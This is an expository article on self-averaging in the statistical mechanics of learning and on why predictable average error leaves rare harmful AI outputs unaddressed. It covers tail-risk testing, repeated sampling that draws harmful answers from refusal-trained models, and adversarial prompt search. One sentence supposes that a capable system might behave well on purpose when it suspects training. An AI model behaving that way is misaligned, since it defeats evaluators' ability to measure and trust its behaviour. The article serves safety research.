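# Self-averaging in learning theory and the problem of rare dangerous behaviour in AI systems

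## What do self-averaging and rarity mean for a learning system?

A quantity measured on a large random system is self-averaging if it takes nearly the same value in almost every copy of the system, even though the copies differ in their details. The idea comes from the physics of disordered materials, such as magnets with scattered impurities. Physicists later applied it to neural networks, where the training examples and the starting weights (the network's adjustable numbers before training) take the place of the impurities. Self-averaging is why researchers can use a theory to predict a large network's error rate without knowing which examples it was trained on.

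People who work on AI safety often also need to know whether one of these networks will do something very harmful once in a million or a billion uses. An average error rate may be almost no help in predicting that. Both "self-averaging" and "rare" need exact definitions before anyone can relate them, and "rare" is harder to define.

### From coin tosses to disordered magnets

The law of large numbers is the simplest case. If you toss a fair coin n times, the expected count of heads is n/2, and the variance (the average squared distance from the expected count) is n/4. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, grows from 5 heads in 100 tosses to 500 in a million, but it shrinks from 10% of the expected count to 0.1%. The variance divided by the square of the expected count is (n/4)/(n/2)², or 1/n.

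Self-averaging uses the same ratio for systems much more complicated than a row of coins. Let X be a quantity measured on a random system of size N. Its relative variance is

R = Var(X) / E[X]²

where the mean E[X] and the variance run over random instances of the system. X is self-averaging if R goes to zero as N grows, so that one large instance represents them all.

Ilya Lifshitz, a Soviet physicist and one of the founders of the theory of disordered systems, introduced the notion of self-averaging. He had in mind problems such as describing the energy levels of a solid with an irregular structure, which he surveyed in *Energy spectrum structure and quantum states of disordered condensed systems* (Lifshitz, 1965). The irregularities in such a solid stay fixed while everything else moves. Physicists call this quenched disorder, meaning randomness that is fixed before the system runs.

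Spin glasses are magnets with quenched disorder, meaning that the couplings between their atoms are random but fixed. Castellani and Cavagna point out in *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians* that if a spin glass's physical properties depended on its particular couplings, each piece of material would need its own theory. Self-averaging makes a general theory possible because the free energy per atom, from which physicists derive most other thermal properties, has a variance across samples that falls as 1/N, where N is the number of atoms.

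Wiseman and Domany (1995), in *Lack of Self-Averaging in Critical Disordered Systems*, explain why the variance falls as the sample grows, using an argument they credit to the physicist Robert Brout. The argument starts with a large sample cut into n blocks, each much wider than the correlation length, which is the distance over which one part of the material influences another. If we ignore what happens at the boundaries between blocks, the value for the whole sample is an average of n nearly independent block values, so its variance falls as 1/n, as in the coin-tossing argument.

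The argument needs independent blocks, but a material has none at its critical point, the temperature at which it changes phase, because the correlation length there is as large as the sample. Wiseman and Domany simulated magnets with random couplings on a square lattice. Far from the critical point, the variance of every quantity they examined fell in inverse proportion to the lattice's area. At the critical point, the relative variance of the magnetisation showed no sign of vanishing as the lattice grew, while the variance of the energy still fell, but more slowly. *Directed polymers and Randomness* calls a quantity strongly self-averaging if R falls as 1/N, weakly self-averaging if R falls as a slower power of N, and non-self-averaging if R settles at a constant. To study a non-self-averaging quantity, a researcher needs many instances, however large each one is.

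Self-averaging is a property of a particular quantity, so one quantity in a system can self-average while another does not. In the simulations of *Scattering theory of transport through disordered magnets* (2019), the relative variance of the conductance grew with the length of the magnet, while the relative variance of its logarithm shrank. To see how this can happen, suppose Y follows a normal distribution with mean N and variance N, and let X = exp(Y). The relative variance of Y is 1/N, so Y is strongly self-averaging, but the relative variance of X is exp(N) − 1, which grows exponentially with N. At N = 100, the median of X is exp(100), but rare, extremely large values raise its mean to exp(150), which only about one instance in 3.5 million reaches.

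### Typical behaviour in learning

The last example is a reason to distinguish "typical" from "average". Typical behaviour is what occurs with probability tending to one, as the system grows, under a stated probability distribution. It need not be the average or the single most probable outcome. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but that sequence is so improbable that nobody will ever see it. A typical sequence has about 600 heads.

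In learning theory the "instance" is usually a training set. *Learning curves for Soft Margin Classifiers* studies machines that separate two classes of examples with a boundary while tolerating some points on the wrong side. It considers the limit in which the dimension N of the problem and the number of examples M go to infinity with M/N held constant. In that limit, the generalisation error (the error on new examples) for almost every training set equals the average over all training sets. Training one large machine on one large training set should therefore give an error close to the predicted one. Worst-case analysis, the older style of learning theory, instead gives bounds that hold for every training set, including contrived ones that won't arise in practice.

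Other typical statements concern a network's random connections. In *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, Scardecchia (2025) derives a formula for the number of fixed points of a random recurrent network, which are the activity patterns that the network stays in once it reaches them. When the network is large, the formula holds for almost every draw of the connections.

Not every property of a learning system self-averages. According to *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021), correlation functions can fluctuate considerably from one realisation of the disorder to another, even though the free entropy (the free energy up to sign and scale) self-averages. The systems for which theorists can do the calculations are also simple. Horner and Kühn (1996), reviewing about a decade of physicists' work in *Neural Networks*, describe the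 approach as quantitative analysis of "heavily schematized situations" and add that someone still has to show that the main trends survive once the simplifications are removed.

### Concentration

Self-averaging is a statement about a limit, and real networks have some definite size. Concentration is the finite-size counterpart: a bound on how far a function of many random variables strays from its mean or median. The prototype, as *Concentration inequalities for non-Lipschitz functions with bounded derivatives of higher order* (2013) describes it, is the Gaussian inequality. Let x be a list of n independent standard normal numbers, and let f be an L-Lipschitz function of that list. Then for every t > 0

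P(|f(x) − E f(x)| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−t² / 2L²).

A function f is L-Lipschitz if |f(x) − f(y)| is at most L times the distance between x and y, for every pair of points. A small change in the input can therefore change the output only a little. Because the bound must hold everywhere, a function that is flat except in one tiny, steep region needs an L large enough for the steep region. A yes-or-no verdict, 0 on one side of a threshold and 1 on the other, is not Lipschitz for any L, because an arbitrarily small step across the threshold flips it.

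The related Gaussian Poincaré inequality bounds the variance of f(x) by the average squared size of its gradient, so a steep region that x rarely enters may add little to the bound. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that this inequality controls only the variance, while the Gaussian inequality also shows that large deviations are exponentially unlikely. Similar results hold for variables that aren't normal. McDiarmid's inequality requires only that the inputs be independent and that replacing any one of them change f by a limited amount, so it suits a quantity such as the average score on a set of test prompts.

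A concentration bound leads to self-averaging only when the Lipschitz constant L is small compared with the mean. Two functions of the same random list of n numbers show this. The first is the list's length as a vector, which has a variance of about one half whatever n is and, at n = 10,000, a mean of almost exactly 100. It is 1-Lipschitz, so the chance that it differs from its mean by more than 5 is at most 2 exp(−12.5), about 7 in a million. Its relative variance R is close to 1/(2n), so it also self-averages. The second function is the first number on the list plus 10. It is also 1-Lipschitz and satisfies the same bound, but its mean is 10 and its variance is 1 at every n, so R stays at 1/100 and the function does not self-average.

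Self-averaging alone only weakly constrains the tails. Using only the relative variance, Chebyshev's inequality gives an upper bound of 2% on the chance that the length strays by more than 5. The Gaussian bound on the same event is thousands of times smaller. This gap is most of the problem for anyone concerned with one-in-a-million events, though it hardly matters for the average.

### What varies in a trained model

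The source of randomness in a magnet is fairly clear, but a language model involves several kinds of randomness at once, and people often say "probability" without specifying which kind they mean.

The input varies because users send different prompts. The output can vary even for the same prompt, because a language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text and software then draws from them at random. Training runs also vary in their data, initial weights and order of examples, and a different run would have produced a different model.

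Wiseman and Domany make a similar distinction in physics between the thermal fluctuations of one sample and the differences between samples. Measuring for a long time removes only the fluctuations. A model's sampled outputs resemble the thermal fluctuations, and training runs resemble the physical samples. Asking a deployed model the same question a thousand times reveals a lot about its outputs on that question but nothing about the models that other training runs would have produced.

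Selection belongs with these, although it is not random. An optimiser (a procedure that searches for whatever scores highest), a user who keeps the best of twenty answers, and an adversary searching for a harmful prompt all choose on the basis of the result.

| Source of variation | What changes | What stays fixed | What the average describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The prompt, drawn from some population | The weights | One model's failure rate over that population |
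| Sampled output | The random draws that pick the text | The weights and the prompt | The chance of failure on that one prompt |
| Training run | Data, initialisation, order of examples | The architecture and training method | All the models the method could have produced |
| Selection | A prompt, output or model that someone picks for its score | Whatever the selector cannot alter | No average: the result lies at or near an extreme |

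In learning theory, test error is an average over inputs, and saying that it self-averages means that it varies little from one training run to another. Neither the average nor the self-averaging claim accounts for selection among inputs or training runs unless the theorist builds it into the model.

### Rare under which distribution?

A rare event, or tail event, is an outcome with very small probability under a stated distribution. The phrase has no meaning without the distribution.

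Suppose a company has a method for training coding assistants, and the chance of an assistant deleting a user's files is one in a million per request, averaged over training runs, requests and sampled answers. This average could arise in several ways. Every model might have a one-in-a-million chance of deleting files on every request. Every model might instead always delete files on certain odd requests, which make up a millionth of the traffic, and never do so otherwise. Or one training run in a million might produce a model that deletes files on every request, while all the other runs produce harmless models.

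The company now deploys one model, which answers ten million requests. If the risk is the same on every request, the company should expect about ten deletions, spread randomly among its users. If the risk comes from the unusual requests, it should again expect about ten, so it can't tell these two cases apart from the total alone. In the second case, though, anyone who learns one of those requests can cause a deletion at will. If the risk comes from the training run, the company will almost certainly see no deletions, but if it does see any, it will see ten million.

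The effect of selecting requests differs just as much between the two cases. When every request carries the same one-in-a-million risk of a deletion, searching for a dangerous prompt doesn't help, but repeating any request a million times gives a 63% chance of at least one deletion. When the risk comes only from a few unusual requests that always cause a deletion, finding one of them raises the chance of a deletion from one in a million to certainty.

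Self-averaging distinguishes only some of these cases. Let X be the failure rate of one model over all its requests. Whether every request carries the same risk or the odd requests carry all of it, every training run gives the same X, so the relative variance is zero. If one training run in a million is bad, the relative variance is about a million. Proof that the failure rate self-averages would therefore be strong evidence against the bad training run, but the company still would not know whether some particular request makes the model delete files every time.

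Large learning systems have predictable typical behaviour. How much can we learn from this about harmful behaviour that is rare under the distribution in question, or that selection has made common? Where typical behaviour doesn't help us estimate the probability of harmful behaviour, can another theory or measurement do so, and how much should we trust the estimate?

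## How does the statistical mechanics of learning predict a network's performance?

The perceptron is one of the simplest networks that can learn, and physicists can calculate its typical error in full. It takes N numbers as input, multiplies each by its own weight, adds the products, and outputs +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. If we picture the N weights as an arrow in N dimensions, the perceptron outputs +1 for every input on the arrow's side of a flat boundary at right angles to the arrow.

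### A teacher and a student

Theorists use two perceptrons, each with N weights, to study learning. The "teacher" has fixed weights B and supplies the correct labels for P random inputs. The "student" has weights W, which training adjusts using only those labelled examples. Theorists let P and N grow while keeping the number of examples per weight, α = P/N, constant.

The student's error on new inputs depends on one number, the overlap

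R = B·W / (|B| |W|).

(The letter is traditional, and has nothing to do with the relative variance.) The overlap is the cosine of the angle θ between the two arrows. In the plane that contains both arrows, the two boundaries are lines that also cross at the angle θ. The perceptrons disagree about any input that falls in the two opposite wedges between these lines, and the wedges take up 2θ of the full 2π. If the inputs have no preferred direction, the chance of disagreement is therefore θ/π. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* writes this as

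ε = arccos(R)/π.

A student with R = 0 is wrong half the time, the same as guessing. The error is 33% at R = 0.5, 14% at R = 0.9, and 4.5% at R = 0.99. If the labels are noisy, even a perfect student will disagree with some of them. *Non-equilibrium physics* (2023) adds random noise of variance σ² to the inputs before the teacher labels them, which changes the formula to arccos(R/√(1+σ²))/π. With σ = 0.5, a student with exactly the teacher's weights disagrees with 15% of the labels.

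R is an order parameter: a theorist who knows R can calculate the error without knowing any of the N weights.

### Which students does training produce?

Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, assume that training is partly random and ends in a Gibbs distribution over students, so the theory does not follow a training algorithm step by step. The probability of ending with weights W is proportional to exp(−βE(W)), where E(W) is the number of training examples that W gets wrong and β is the inverse of a temperature. At a very high temperature, every student is almost equally likely. At zero temperature, only the students with the fewest mistakes remain, and they are all equally likely. *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* limits the analysis to algorithms that lead to this distribution, which an ordinary training run may not produce.

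To turn these proportions into probabilities, we divide by their sum over all students,

Z = Σ exp(−βE(W)),

which physicists call the partition function. At zero temperature, if some student can fit all the examples, Z is just the number of students that do.

The likely value of R depends on a competition between fit and number. Students that resemble the teacher fit the examples better, but there are far fewer of them. Suppose that every weight must be +1 or −1. With 1,000 weights, about 10^299 students agree with the teacher on exactly half of them (R = 0), and only about 10^85 agree on 95% of them (R = 0.9). In general the number of students with overlap R is about exp(N s(R)), where

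s(R) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p), with p = (1+R)/2.

Here p is the fraction of weights on which student and teacher agree, and log is the natural logarithm.

The competition is easiest to calculate at high temperature, a case that *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* works through. A student then loses very little probability for each mistake, so training needs a great many examples to have any effect. Over so many examples, a student's error rate on the training set is nearly the same as its error rate on new inputs, and we can replace E(W) with αNε(R). The combined probability of all the students with overlap R is then proportional to

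exp(N [s(R) − αβ ε(R)]).

N multiplies the whole bracket, so with N = 1,000, raising the bracket by just 0.02 makes an overlap about 500 million times more probable. Nearly all the probability is therefore concentrated near the value of R that maximises the bracket. At this value, the error falls gradually to about 30% as αβ rises to 1.7, and then jumps to zero.

### Where self-averaging enters

We can safely replace the number of mistakes a student makes on the training set with its average if we chose the student before drawing the training set. *The Dynamics of a Genetic Algorithm for a Simple Learning Problem* gives this number a mean of αNε and a variance of αNε(1−ε). The relative variance falls as 1/N, as it does for coin tosses, so the number of mistakes is strongly self-averaging.

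Training, however, selects the student using the examples. There are 2^N binary students, and some of them will fit any given training set partly by luck. A different training set would favour different students and give a different value of Z. The theory has to account for this dependence on the training set outside the high-temperature limit.

Statistical mechanics can predict a network's performance because log Z, divided by N, self-averages even though Z does not. At zero temperature, we can see why by adding the examples one at a time. Each new example eliminates the students that get it wrong, which multiplies Z by the fraction that remain. After αN examples, Z is the starting number of students times αN random factors, so log Z is a constant plus a sum of αN random terms. This argument is not a proof, because the factors are not independent, but it is why we expect log Z to behave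 like the sums in the law of large numbers.

The overlap R also self-averages. Almost every training set of αN examples produces a student with nearly the same R, and therefore nearly the same error.

### Why the theory averages log Z

Averaging Z over training sets is much easier than averaging log Z, because the examples are independent and each contributes the same factor to the average, E[Z]. The logarithm of this average, log E[Z], is called the annealed average, but the quenched average, E[log Z], is the one that describes a typical training set.

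The average of a random quantity can differ greatly from its typical value. Suppose Z is a product of 100 independent factors, each equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.6. The average factor is 1.05, so the average product is 1.05^100, or about 131. But a typical product has about 50 factors of each kind, which gives (1.5 × 0.6)^50 = 0.9^50, or about 0.005.

Rare products account for the difference. A product needs at least 62 factors of 1.5 to exceed the average, and only about 1% of products have that many. More than half of the average comes from products with at least 71 factors of 1.5, which occur about once in 62,000 tries. If you averaged a thousand simulated products, you would usually get a number far below 131, because your sample would be missing the rare products that contribute most of the average.

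As in the earlier example of exp(Y), the logarithm self-averages but the quantity itself does not. With 10,000 factors, the logarithm is about −527, give or take 46. So to predict what one large system will do, a theorist should average the logarithm and then take the exponential.

### The replica trick

Averages of log Z are hard to calculate directly. The replica trick replaces them with averages of powers of Z. When n is small, Z^n = exp(n log Z) is close to 1 + n log Z, and therefore

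E[log Z] = lim (E[Z^n] − 1)/n as n goes to 0.

The quantity (1/n) log E[Z^n] has the same limit. For the product of 100 factors, we can calculate it exactly at any n, because E[Z^n] is ((1.5^n + 0.6^n)/2)^100.

| n | (1/n) log E[Z^n] | Corresponding value of Z |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.3 | about 600,000 |
| 1 (annealed) | 4.88 | 131 |
| 0.1 | −4.22 | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | −5.16 | 0.006 |
| limit at 0 (quenched) | −5.27 | 0.005 |

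Lowering n reduces the influence of the rare, very large products, until at n = 0 only the typical ones count. (Large-deviations theorists keep n away from zero when they want to study the rare instances.)

For a perceptron, E[Z^n] is hard to write down for every n, but when n is a whole number, Z^n is a sum over all groups of n students, or replicas, that learn from the same training set. Averaging over the training set removes the individual examples and leaves an expression that depends only on the overlaps of the n students with the teacher and with one another. The simplest assumption is that every student has the same overlap R with the teacher and every pair of students has the same overlap q. The expression then contains n as a variable that need not be a whole number, so the theorist can let n go to zero and solve for R and q.

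The replica method is not a proof. The theorist derives a formula for a whole number of students, n, and then applies it as n goes to zero. The theorist also lets N go to infinity before n goes to zero, although the definition requires the opposite order. *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* (Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, 1996) gives a rigorous alternative, but it requires knowing the input distribution and covers only finite sets of possible students. Haussler and colleagues accepted that the replica method gives exact results when used skilfully, but noted that nobody had yet justified exchanging the limits.

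### The jump to perfect generalisation

Binary perceptrons are a finite set, so they are a good test of both methods. The rigorous method counts the students that survive training, meaning those that label every training example correctly. A student with error ε gets all αN examples right with probability (1−ε)^(αN). If we write s(ε) for the same entropy as before, now as a function of the error, the average number of survivors with error ε is about

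exp(N [s(ε) + α log(1−ε)]).

When N = 1,000 and ε = 25%, the exponent is about +14 with 1,400 examples, so about a million such students survive on average. With 1,500 examples the exponent is about −15, and the average falls to less than one millionth. The chance that at least one student with this error survives can't be larger than this average, so almost certainly none survive.

Haussler and colleagues show that the bracket is negative at every error above zero once α exceeds 1.448. Beyond that point, the teacher's weights are almost certainly the only ones that fit all the examples. As α passes 1.448, the bound on the error drops abruptly from about 25% to zero.

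The replica calculation puts the jump earlier, at α = 1.245, and Haussler and colleagues report that exhaustive enumeration with up to 32 weights is consistent with this. The gap between 1.245 and 1.448 illustrates the difference between quenched and annealed averages. At α = 1.4, the average number of surviving wrong students is enormous, yet according to the replica calculation a typical training set leaves none. Students with similar weights tend to survive or fail together, and the average comes almost entirely from rare training sets that leave huge numbers of them.

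Baum and Lyuu (1991), in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, proved that the jump occurs for inputs made up of +1s and −1s. Their proof needed α = 2.0821, but their numerical results suggested that perfect generalisation holds down to about 1.5. These results concern which weights fit the examples, but a practical algorithm may fail to find those weights, since solutions of the binary perceptron tend to be isolated from one another.

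Older worst-case bounds on the error fall smoothly, in proportion to N/P, with no jump. Because the smallest possible nonzero error is of order 1/√N, they guarantee perfect learning only after on the order of N^(3/2) examples. For N = 10,000 that is on the order of a million examples, while the counting argument gives about 14,500. The worst-case bounds are a poor guide to what happens here, although they are correct and hold for input distributions that the counting argument doesn't cover.

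The theory also describes gradual learning. Seung and colleagues found that the number of examples needed for a given improvement should generally grow in proportion to the number of adjustable weights. When the weights vary continuously and the network's output is smooth, the error eventually falls as an inverse power of the number of examples. *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, 1990) gives this power as one when the training error is a smooth function of the weights, so doubling the number of examples late in training halves the error.

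Seung and colleagues compared the annealed shortcut with the full replica theory. The shortcut gave very good approximations when the student could in principle reproduce the teacher exactly, but when no student could, it generally failed to predict the shape of the learning curve. This is a serious limitation because few practical tasks have a rule that a network of fixed design can match perfectly.

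### When one instance does not represent the rest

Critical points are the best-known exception to self-averaging. The magnets that Wiseman and Domany simulated stopped self-averaging at their critical temperature, and a learning system can do the same at a critical number of examples. Haussler and colleagues analyse a task simple enough to see this directly.

The task has N switches, and a rule outputs "yes" when every switch in some chosen set is on. The true rule always outputs "yes". Each example sets every switch on or off with equal probability and has the label "yes", so it eliminates every rule that requires a switch that is off. The probability that a given switch has been on in all m examples is 2^(−m). If j switches have been on in every example, the worst rule that fits the examples requires all j of them to be on, and its error is 1 − 2^(−j).

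Suppose N is 2^20, about a million. After 10 examples, about a thousand switches remain, and the worst rule is wrong almost every time. After 30 examples, 99.9% of training sets have eliminated every switch, and the error is zero. In both cases, almost all training sets give nearly the same error. But after exactly 20 examples, the number of remaining switches averages one and follows a Poisson distribution. About 37% of training sets give an error of zero, another 37% give 50%, and 18% give 75%. A larger N doesn't reduce this variation, since the same percentages apply whenever the number of examples equals the base-2 logarithm of N.

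Coexisting phases are a problem even away from a critical point. In the high-temperature perceptron, the perfect student becomes the most probable outcome when αβ passes 1.7, but a second, lower peak in the probability persists until αβ reaches about 2.08. At αβ = 1.9 this second peak has an error of 26%. Training that starts from random weights and changes them a few at a time can remain near it for a time that grows exponentially with N. Two runs on the same data may therefore finish with errors of 26% and zero, and their average of 13% describes neither run. Sompolinsky and colleagues found the same kind of coexistence in perceptrons with discrete weights, where a poor, glassy state persists alongside perfect generalisation for intermediate numbers of examples. Seung and colleagues found that tasks no student can perform perfectly may have many equally good solutions with high barriers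 between them.

In a small system, the theory may be right about the average even though individual instances vary widely around it, as short runs of coin tosses do. Size here means the number of parts that contribute independently, which may be far smaller than the number of weights. If a behaviour depends on fifty training examples, adding a billion weights does not necessarily make it more predictable.

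Heavy-tailed data can weaken self-averaging even in a large system. Suppose the loss on an example exceeds x with probability x^(−1.5), for every x above 1. The mean loss is 3, but the variance is infinite because a few huge losses dominate it. The average over n examples still converges to 3, but its scatter shrinks as n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2). A thousand times as much data reduces the scatter by a factor of 10, compared with 32 for data with finite variance. An error rate avoids this problem because each example counts as 0 or 1, so the variance can't be infinite.

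### The "learning mechanics" programme

Physicists who study learning have long preferred typical cases to worst cases. Copelli (1997) presents the statistical mechanics of typical behaviour as a complement to computational learning theory. Ariosto (2025), in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, makes the stronger claim that typical behaviour is more informative and more practical to study than the worst case. The thesis derives an average-case bound on the error of deep networks that depends on the size of the last layer instead of the total number of weights. It reports that this bound improves on earlier ones by several orders of magnitude.

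*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious recent statement of this approach. It argues that a theory of realistic networks is emerging, which it proposes to call "learning mechanics". The theory would describe how weights, internal representations and performance develop during training. According to the paper, the work leading towards this theory emphasises "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds" and mainly describes coarse statistics that combine many weights or many examples.

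One of their examples is the scaling law, an empirical regularity in which a network's test loss falls as a power of its size, the amount of training data and the computation spent on training. Another concerns sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss as a function of the weights. When researchers train a network with plain gradient descent on the full dataset, in steps of size η, the sharpness typically climbs until it is near 2/η and then stays there. If the loss is λx²/2, the sharpness is λ and each step multiplies x by 1 − ηλ, so the steps overshoot by more and more once λ exceeds 2/η. Real loss surfaces are not quadratic, and their higher-order terms push the weights back towards flatter regions before training diverges.

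These successes are more limited than the perceptron calculation. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no existing framework can reliably predict the exponents of scaling laws in advance across realistic settings, and that most large-scale statistics of a network don't seem to follow any simple law. Much of the theory relies on what they call the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones. It has the same role as the limit of infinite N in the perceptron calculation, but nobody has yet stated it precisely or proved it.

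One of Simon and colleagues' seven requirements for the theory is that it be "humble", meaning reliable about what it covers and clear about what it doesn't cover. They compare it with physics, where students learn a theory together with the conditions under which it breaks down. They expect learning mechanics to fail in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and they accept these failures in exchange for a simple account of the cases they care about.

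They also claim that the theory would help with safety. They argue that governments will probably have to regulate powerful AI systems, and that it is difficult to regulate a technology nobody can describe clearly. A theory that identified the important variables and mechanisms could make oversight more reliable. It could also provide a firmer basis for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained network performs internally. They add that human oversight of AI systems will be easier with a theory that people can understand.

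These benefits are plausible but mostly indirect. Proponents of learning mechanics describe it as the level of study furthest from a model's personality and goals, with interpretability in between. They list "rigorous foundations for AI safety work" among the theory's aims, but none of their ten open problems concerns the probability that a trained model will produce a particular rare output.

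## Why does a predictable average leave rare failures open?

A theory can predict a model's average error almost perfectly without settling whether the model will ever do something disastrous. Suppose the loss on each input lies between 0 and 1, and two models behave identically except on a fraction p of inputs, where one of them fails badly. Their losses on those inputs differ by at most 1, so their average losses differ by at most p. The same limit applies to the average of any other quantity that stays between 0 and 1. If p is smaller than the theory's margin of error, the theory fits both models equally well and can't be used to tell which one fails.

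When p is one in a million, the average losses differ by at most 0.000001. Even a remarkably good theory, one that predicted an error rate of 5% to within a thousandth of its value, would have a margin of error of 0.00005, which is fifty times too wide to separate the two models. The loss used to train language models has no upper limit, so a failure can move that average by more than p, but if each failure added 20 to the loss, the average would still rise by only 0.00002.

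Training has the same problem as prediction because developers mostly train models to do well on average. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that such training can fail to meaningfully control the probability of rare, harmful events.

The failure rate is also an average, of a quantity that equals 1 when the model fails and 0 when it doesn't, so in principle a theory could predict it directly. But the prediction would need a margin of error smaller than the failure rate p, and the usual theory gives only the limit as the system grows. Suppose that a network with N weights fails on a fraction 1,000/N of inputs. The theory would correctly give a limit of zero, but a company whose network has a billion weights and answers a billion queries a day should expect 1,000 failures a day.

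The failure rate also doesn't have to self-average just because the loss does. If half of all training runs produce a model that never fails, and the other half produce one that fails twice in a million inputs, the failure rate has a relative variance of 1, the same as the number of heads in a single coin toss. If the average loss is 0.05, these failures add at most about 4 parts in 10 billion to the loss's relative variance.

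### How much can testing rule out?

If theory can't distinguish the two models, a company can try testing them on random inputs. A model with failure rate p passes all n independent tests with probability (1−p)^n, which is close to exp(−np) when p is small. This probability falls to 5% when np is about 3, so if p is one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

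The same calculation bounds the failure rate when the tester sees no failures. If the true rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests would be less than 5%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. Measuring a rate takes more data than bounding it, because the relative variance of the measured rate is about 1/(np), where p is the true rate. To measure a rate of one in a million to within about 10%, a tester needs 100 failures, which takes about 100 million tests.

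Even these large numbers are small compared with a popular product's traffic. People query language models billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. At a billion queries a day, a model that has passed 3 million tests without a failure could still fail 1,000 times a day. To be 95% confident that the model fails no more than once a day on average, the company would need 3 billion tests without a failure, as many as the queries the model receives in three days.

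Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that testing alone can't establish the very high reliability people want from safety-critical software. A Bayesian calculation shows how slowly confidence builds. If a tester begins by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely and then sees n clean tests, the chance that the next m tests are also clean is (n+1)/(n+m+1). When m equals n, this is only about one half. After 3 million clean tests, the chance of getting through a day of a billion queries without a failure is about 0.3%. Someone with good reasons from outside the tests to think that the model never fails would start from a different distribution and get a higher probability.

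The 3/n bound also depends on conditions that are hard to meet. The tests have to be independent draws from the inputs the model will receive in use, and the catastrophe detector has to catch every failure. If it misses half of them at random, the bound doubles to 6/n. The Alignment Research Center describes several ways the inputs in use could differ from those in testing. Users may encounter situations the testers never considered, or may search for harmful inputs with more resources than the testers had. A capable system might also behave well on purpose when it suspects it is in training. In each case the bound may be badly wrong for the inputs the model receives in use, even though it still holds for the kind of inputs the testers used.

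### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Testers of language models often sample only one answer to each prompt, which ignores the variation in the model's output. Angell and colleagues measured how much this matters, using 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark for testing whether models refuse. One request asks how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. None of the requests used a jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals.

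They put these requests to five fairly small models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. They first took one answer per request by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next piece of text. They then drew 10,000 answers per request at random from the model's probabilities. A separate judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and they counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

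| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the greedy test found harmful answers to 5 of the 313 requests, while repeated sampling found them for about 232. Greedy decoding represents the model's behaviour no better than the all-heads sequence represented the biased coin's. Repeating the greedy test doesn't help, since it should produce the same answers every time.

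The right-hand column gives the share of requests for which a harmful answer appeared at least once, which can be high even when almost every individual answer is a refusal. A request that draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples on average has a 63% chance of being counted if it is sampled 10,000 times.

The judge's mistakes matter for the same reason. If the judge scored 10,000 answers per request and wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even for a model that never misbehaved. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the judge flagged no answers for 82% of the requests to Olmo. If it made mistakes at the same rate on every model, they could account for at most about 18% of requests on any of them. However, the judge might make more mistakes on the kind of answers that a particular model gives.

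Sampling more answers also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B at first answered fewer of the requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but by 1,000 samples per request it had answered more of them harmfully. Under greedy decoding the two tie. Such a reversal can happen when one model fails rarely on many requests and the other fails often on a few. For example, model A might give a harmful answer to 70% of requests with probability one in a thousand, and model B to 2% of requests half the time, with neither ever answering the rest harmfully. With one sample per request, B looks worse, since 1% of its answers are harmful compared with 0.07% of A's. With 10,000 samples per request, A looks worse, since it has given at least one harmful answer to 70% of the requests, compared with 2% for B.

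Neither ranking is wrong. B does more harm if each user asks once and accepts the reply, while A is more useful to a determined person who has one particular request and is willing to keep asking. An average over single answers, however precisely someone predicts or measures it, captures only the first of these risks. (Angell and colleagues go on to estimate the individual probabilities with far fewer samples.)

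### Why concentration bounds don't close the gap

The Gaussian concentration inequality controls tails directly, but only for Lipschitz functions. A yes-or-no verdict on whether a model failed is not a Lipschitz function, so the inequality does not cover it.

We can get round this by using a smooth score and counting a failure whenever it passes a threshold. If the inputs are Gaussian, the score is 1-Lipschitz and the threshold is 5 above the mean, the limit on the probability of failure is about 7 in a million, the same as for the length of a random list. If the score is 10-Lipschitz, the same formula gives 1.8, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. One tiny region where the score is steep is enough to make a network's limit this weak, and the failures may be in that region.

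The number of possible inputs causes a separate difficulty. If scores concentrate across training runs, the model's score on any one prompt chosen in advance would be nearly the same in almost every run. But an attacker chooses the prompt after training, by searching for the worst one, and the worst of many scores can be much further from average than a typical score. For example, a standard normal variable has a 95% chance of lying within 2 of zero, but the largest of a million independent draws is typically about 4.9.

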